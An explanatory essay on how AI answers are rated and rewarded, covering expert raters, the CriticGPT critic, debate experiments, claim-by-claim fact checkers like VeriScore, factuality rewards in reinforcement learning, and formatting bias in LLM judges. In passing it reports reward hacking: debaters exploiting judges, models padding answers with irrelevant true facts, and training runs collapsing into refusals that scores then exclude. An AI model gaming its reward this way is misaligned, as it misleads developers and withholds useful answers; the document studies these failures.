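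On Antidote, a leaderboard Surge AI launched in 2026, lawyers grade legal reasoning, doctors grade medical advice, and senior engineers grade code. Surge says the raters read every word, check every citation, run the code, and spend "up to hours" on a single response. The prompts come from problems the raters had themselves, so they often already know the right answer.

Knowing the outcome may help more than the extra time. In the experiments on catching errors, many raters missed a mistake because they knew nothing that contradicted it. In one of Surge's examples, a user asked where to live near an office in Latham, New York, and a rater from the area found that most of the restaurants in one answer didn't exist. In another example, specialists followed the PubMed links in an essay on dopamine receptors and found real papers that had nothing to do with the claims they were cited for.

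Surge chose these examples to promote its product. The launch post doesn't report how often raters catch errors, how often two raters agree, or how raters compare with ordinary voters on the same answers. Raters also grade taste, such as the right tone for an apology, so a high rank on Antidote doesn't reflect accuracy alone.

The best independent support comes from Wu and Aji's experiment, in which graduates caught about 65% of answers with major errors and crowdworkers caught about 19%. If raters in both groups who miss an error choose a polished wrong answer 70% of the time, one graduate picks the right answer about 75% of the time, and a majority of three does so about 85% of the time. Under the same assumption, one crowdworker picks the right answer only 43% of the time, and adding more crowdworkers doesn't help. So when quick raters share a bias, a few careful ratings are more useful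 than any number of quick ones.

Careful ratings take a lot of time, though. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on about 39,000 Arena comparisons. At an hour per answer, experts would need about 78,000 hours to judge that many pairs, which is a year of full-time work for about 39 people. Ratings like Antidote's are therefore more practical for testing a finished model than for training one.

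Time and experience also don't guarantee that raters find errors. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per answer, compared with Surge's two seconds. They could run the code and consult manuals. Language models still caught substantially more of the bugs that other contractors had planted. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame the contractors' short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

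### Giving raters an AI critic

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to combine the models' thoroughness with human judgement. They trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to read a question and an answer and list problems, quoting the passage each comment refers to.

Training a critic on human ratings could repeat the original problem, because raters may prefer a critique that merely sounds sharp. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Raters comparing critiques could then check whether each had found the known bug. The team used these ratings to train a reward model, then used that model to train the critic with reinforcement learning. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests.

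On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments also wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone.

But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers didn't know which balance between the two would produce the best training data. Contractors working with CriticGPT removed some of its bad comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone and had fewer false alarms, though still more than those of contractors working without it.

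The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

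The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't show that the critic quadrupled the catch rate. If 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers had a serious fault, a critic that flagged 80% of the faulty answers and 16% of the sound ones would raise 48 correct alarms and about 150 false ones, so 24% of its alarms would be correct. These detection rates are invented, but they show how a critic can help reviewers decide where to look even if most of its alarms are false. The reviewers may also have believed some false alarms, just as Si and colleagues' participants often believed GPT-3.5's wrong explanations.

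A critic model's mistakes could be worse for training than an equal number of independent human mistakes. McAleese and colleagues raise the concern that if every annotator reads comments from the same model, its errors will bias all their ratings in the same way. Training a chatbot on the improved ratings was too expensive, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better chatbot.

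### Letting two models argue

A rater who reads one critique sees only one side of the argument. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full debate takes about two and a half minutes to read at an average speed.

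People chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The single adviser is closer to ordinary RLHF, in which each answer contains only arguments in its own favor.

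The improvement is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject, so their starting accuracy isn't representative of ordinary raters. The debate group also started ten points below the other group, which left it more room to improve. When judges answered a question about a related claim after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise too could easily be due to chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

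Debate was less reliable when language models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance might explain the fall.

Carro and colleagues review earlier results, which were also mixed. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. More recently, researchers have used debate to train models. One project improved accuracy in mathematics, but its debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary feedback from an AI model.

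### Splitting an answer into claims

Software can also check an answer claim by claim, as in Arena's factuality audit. Two well-known methods are SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) and a successor, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024).

For example, a chatbot might write, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes. Her work was like a lamp in a dark room. She died in 1936." A language model first splits this answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "She died in 1936" becomes "Marie Curie died in 1936". VeriScore leaves out the comparison to a lamp because nobody could verify it. SAFE extracts everything, then rewrites vague references and removes claims it labels irrelevant.

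The software then searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results. A language model checks whether the results support the claim. Curie died in 1934, so the last claim fails this check.

The final step turns these decisions into a score. If S of the answer's T claims have support, its precision is P = S/T. To give credit for detail, both methods also calculate R = min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims expected of a complete answer. The combined score is

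F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

The table shows the result for the Curie answer and two shorter versions, with K set to 4.

| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Precision | R | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims | 2 of 3 | 67% | 50% | 0.57 |
| Without the date of death | 2 of 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Birth only | 1 of 1 | 100% | 25% | 0.40 |

The last two versions have the same precision. The combined score rises when the false date is removed and falls when a true fact is removed. But the choice of K is fairly arbitrary. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of the models under test, so adding a model that makes more claims can lower the other models' scores.

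Splitting an answer into claims seems to be the easier part. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted, and all but one matched the original answer. But the methods differ in which claims they count. Three people compared lists from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. They complained that SAFE counted the same fact several times and included trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number".

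Deciding whether a claim is true is harder. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 claims from search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and counted claims with no majority as inconclusive. In the full set of 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so it rejects most of them because the search found too little evidence.

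Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured how this affects accuracy. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, higher than the 78% on which the two agreed with each other. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on these decisions could therefore learn to leave out true facts that are hard to find online.

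The source of evidence also affects the scores. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points and the models' ranking changed. *FactAlign* (2024) had found that replacing Google with a Wikipedia search made little difference, since its counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's. The two findings are compatible, because two methods' counts can rise and fall together even if one method's are consistently lower.

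### When precision becomes the reward

A developer can use such a checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did at Meta in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Rewarding precision alone would encourage the same omissions as Arena's factuality ranking, but rewarding detail as well lets a model raise its reward by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model called him an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

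Their reward for an answer has three parts:

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J.

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses λ and μ to set how much detail and relevance count. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different parts of the reward. The table shows the results, averaged over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

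| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training for precision made answers more detailed, probably because of the extra 1 in F/(T + 1), which Chen and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. One correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91, so their version of precision already rewards longer lists of facts. The model raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. With the relevance term, it lost less than two points of precision, and its answers beat the original model's more than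 half the time.

Checking every answer during training takes a lot of hardware. Chen and colleagues cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds by running many steps at once. This took 32 high-end graphics processors, in addition to the 40 that trained the model and generated its answers. They did not have people verify the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They tested the model with the original VeriScore, which uses different language models from their faster version. But both versions search and score the same way, so a model that had learned to exploit a weakness in the method could still score well.

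Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and those of four other factuality methods, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They tested Chen and colleagues' method with only a tenth of the original training. Precision rose by one to three points and detail fell slightly, but this is weak evidence of what the full training would do.

When they trained the same small Llama model with all five methods, almost nothing clearly improved on the original. They ran each method only once and with less training than its inventors had used. Larger models might also respond differently. But the experiment shows how a factuality score can improve without better answers:

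- FAITH, a method that rewards brief answers, had the highest precision on biographies. Its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell from 42% to 17%.
- FLAME raised accuracy on the short factual questions that the model chose to answer from 18% to 22%. The model had started declining more of them, and its share of correct answers across all questions stayed at about 3%.

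Amatya and colleagues also criticise Chen and colleagues' reward because it gives credit for true but irrelevant claims. In their rerun, 36% of the biographies contained such claims. That was at the low end of the range for models that wrote long answers, so the rerun doesn't show that the reward made these claims more common.

Another way to discourage omissions is to write down in advance what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question before training, and combines it with a preference-based reward model for readability and a penalty for excessive length. Unlike checking only the claims an answer makes, using a checklist can in principle reveal what the answer leaves out. However, the method depends on the checklist being right, and the preference-based model makes the reward depend partly on raters'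 tastes again.

### Answers a program can check

Checking takes much less work when a question has one short answer, because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. The developer still has to decide how to score "I don't know". If right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, the model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know".

KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A model that is right with probability p scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average by answering. Since declining scores 1, the reward favours answering only when p is above two thirds. If declining scored 0, the threshold would drop to one third.

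This works well if the model can tell which answers it knows. The untrained Llama model got only about 3% of the short factual questions right. A model that was right that rarely and couldn't tell its good guesses from its bad ones would earn about −0.9 points by guessing and 1 by declining, so it should decline every time. Some of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals. The version released by KnowRL's developers doesn't collapse completely, but it declines most of these questions, and its published score improves partly because the score excludes refusals.

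A program that checks only the final answer also rewards reasoning that contains guesses or fabricated claims, if the answer happens to be right (*FARCA*, 2026). *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) addresses this with a second reward, for which a language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence.

Success on checkable questions doesn't necessarily carry over to longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that the precision of long answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason through problems, was 10 and 13 points lower than that of comparable models without that training. They suspect that the training concentrated on mathematics and programming and neglected facts. Both models date from early 2025, and the comparison doesn't show whether newer ones have the same problem.

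### Replacing raters with LLM judges

An LLM judge costs far less than a person and doesn't get tired, but formatting may sway it more. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings, bullet points and bold text and the other in plain prose. Two people judged 30 of these pairs.

| Judge | Chose the formatted answer |
|---|---|
| Two people combined | 57% |
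| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |

Four of the five models chose the formatted answer more often than the people did, and the two Gemini models almost always did. But the human figure comes from just two people, one of them Soumik himself, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik gives that figure a margin of error of 13 points either way, so the gap between the people and the Gemini models is still wide, but the difference between the people and Llama is less certain. Soumik excluded the responses of a third person, who chose the first answer all 30 times. Human raters can evidently be careless in ways that LLM judges aren't.

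The judges' bias on length varied more. Llama and both Gemini models favored answers padded with extra detail, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly favored the shorter version. When the longer answer was actually more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time. Using several different judges could therefore reduce length bias, but would reduce formatting bias less if most of the judges share it.

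Written scoring rubrics didn't help much on their own. Soumik asked the judges to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. Their agreement with human voters on 400 comparisons changed by −1 to +2 points. On a harder set, in which the worse answer had superficially attractive features, the rubric lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%.

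Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more on the harder set, where it raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. On the comparisons with human votes, Soumik got the best result by combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash then agreed with the voters 71% of the time, up from 63.5%, for about a tenth of a cent per comparison. But agreement with voters is a poor measure of accuracy if the voters missed the errors.

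Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatting but didn't remove it. The margin by which Claude preferred formatted answers to plain ones fell from 68 to 49 points. A similar preference could affect even a reward that checks facts. The relevance term in Chen and colleagues' formula depends on an LLM judge's choice between two answers, and that judge might favor bold text and bullet points even though the fact checker would ignore them.
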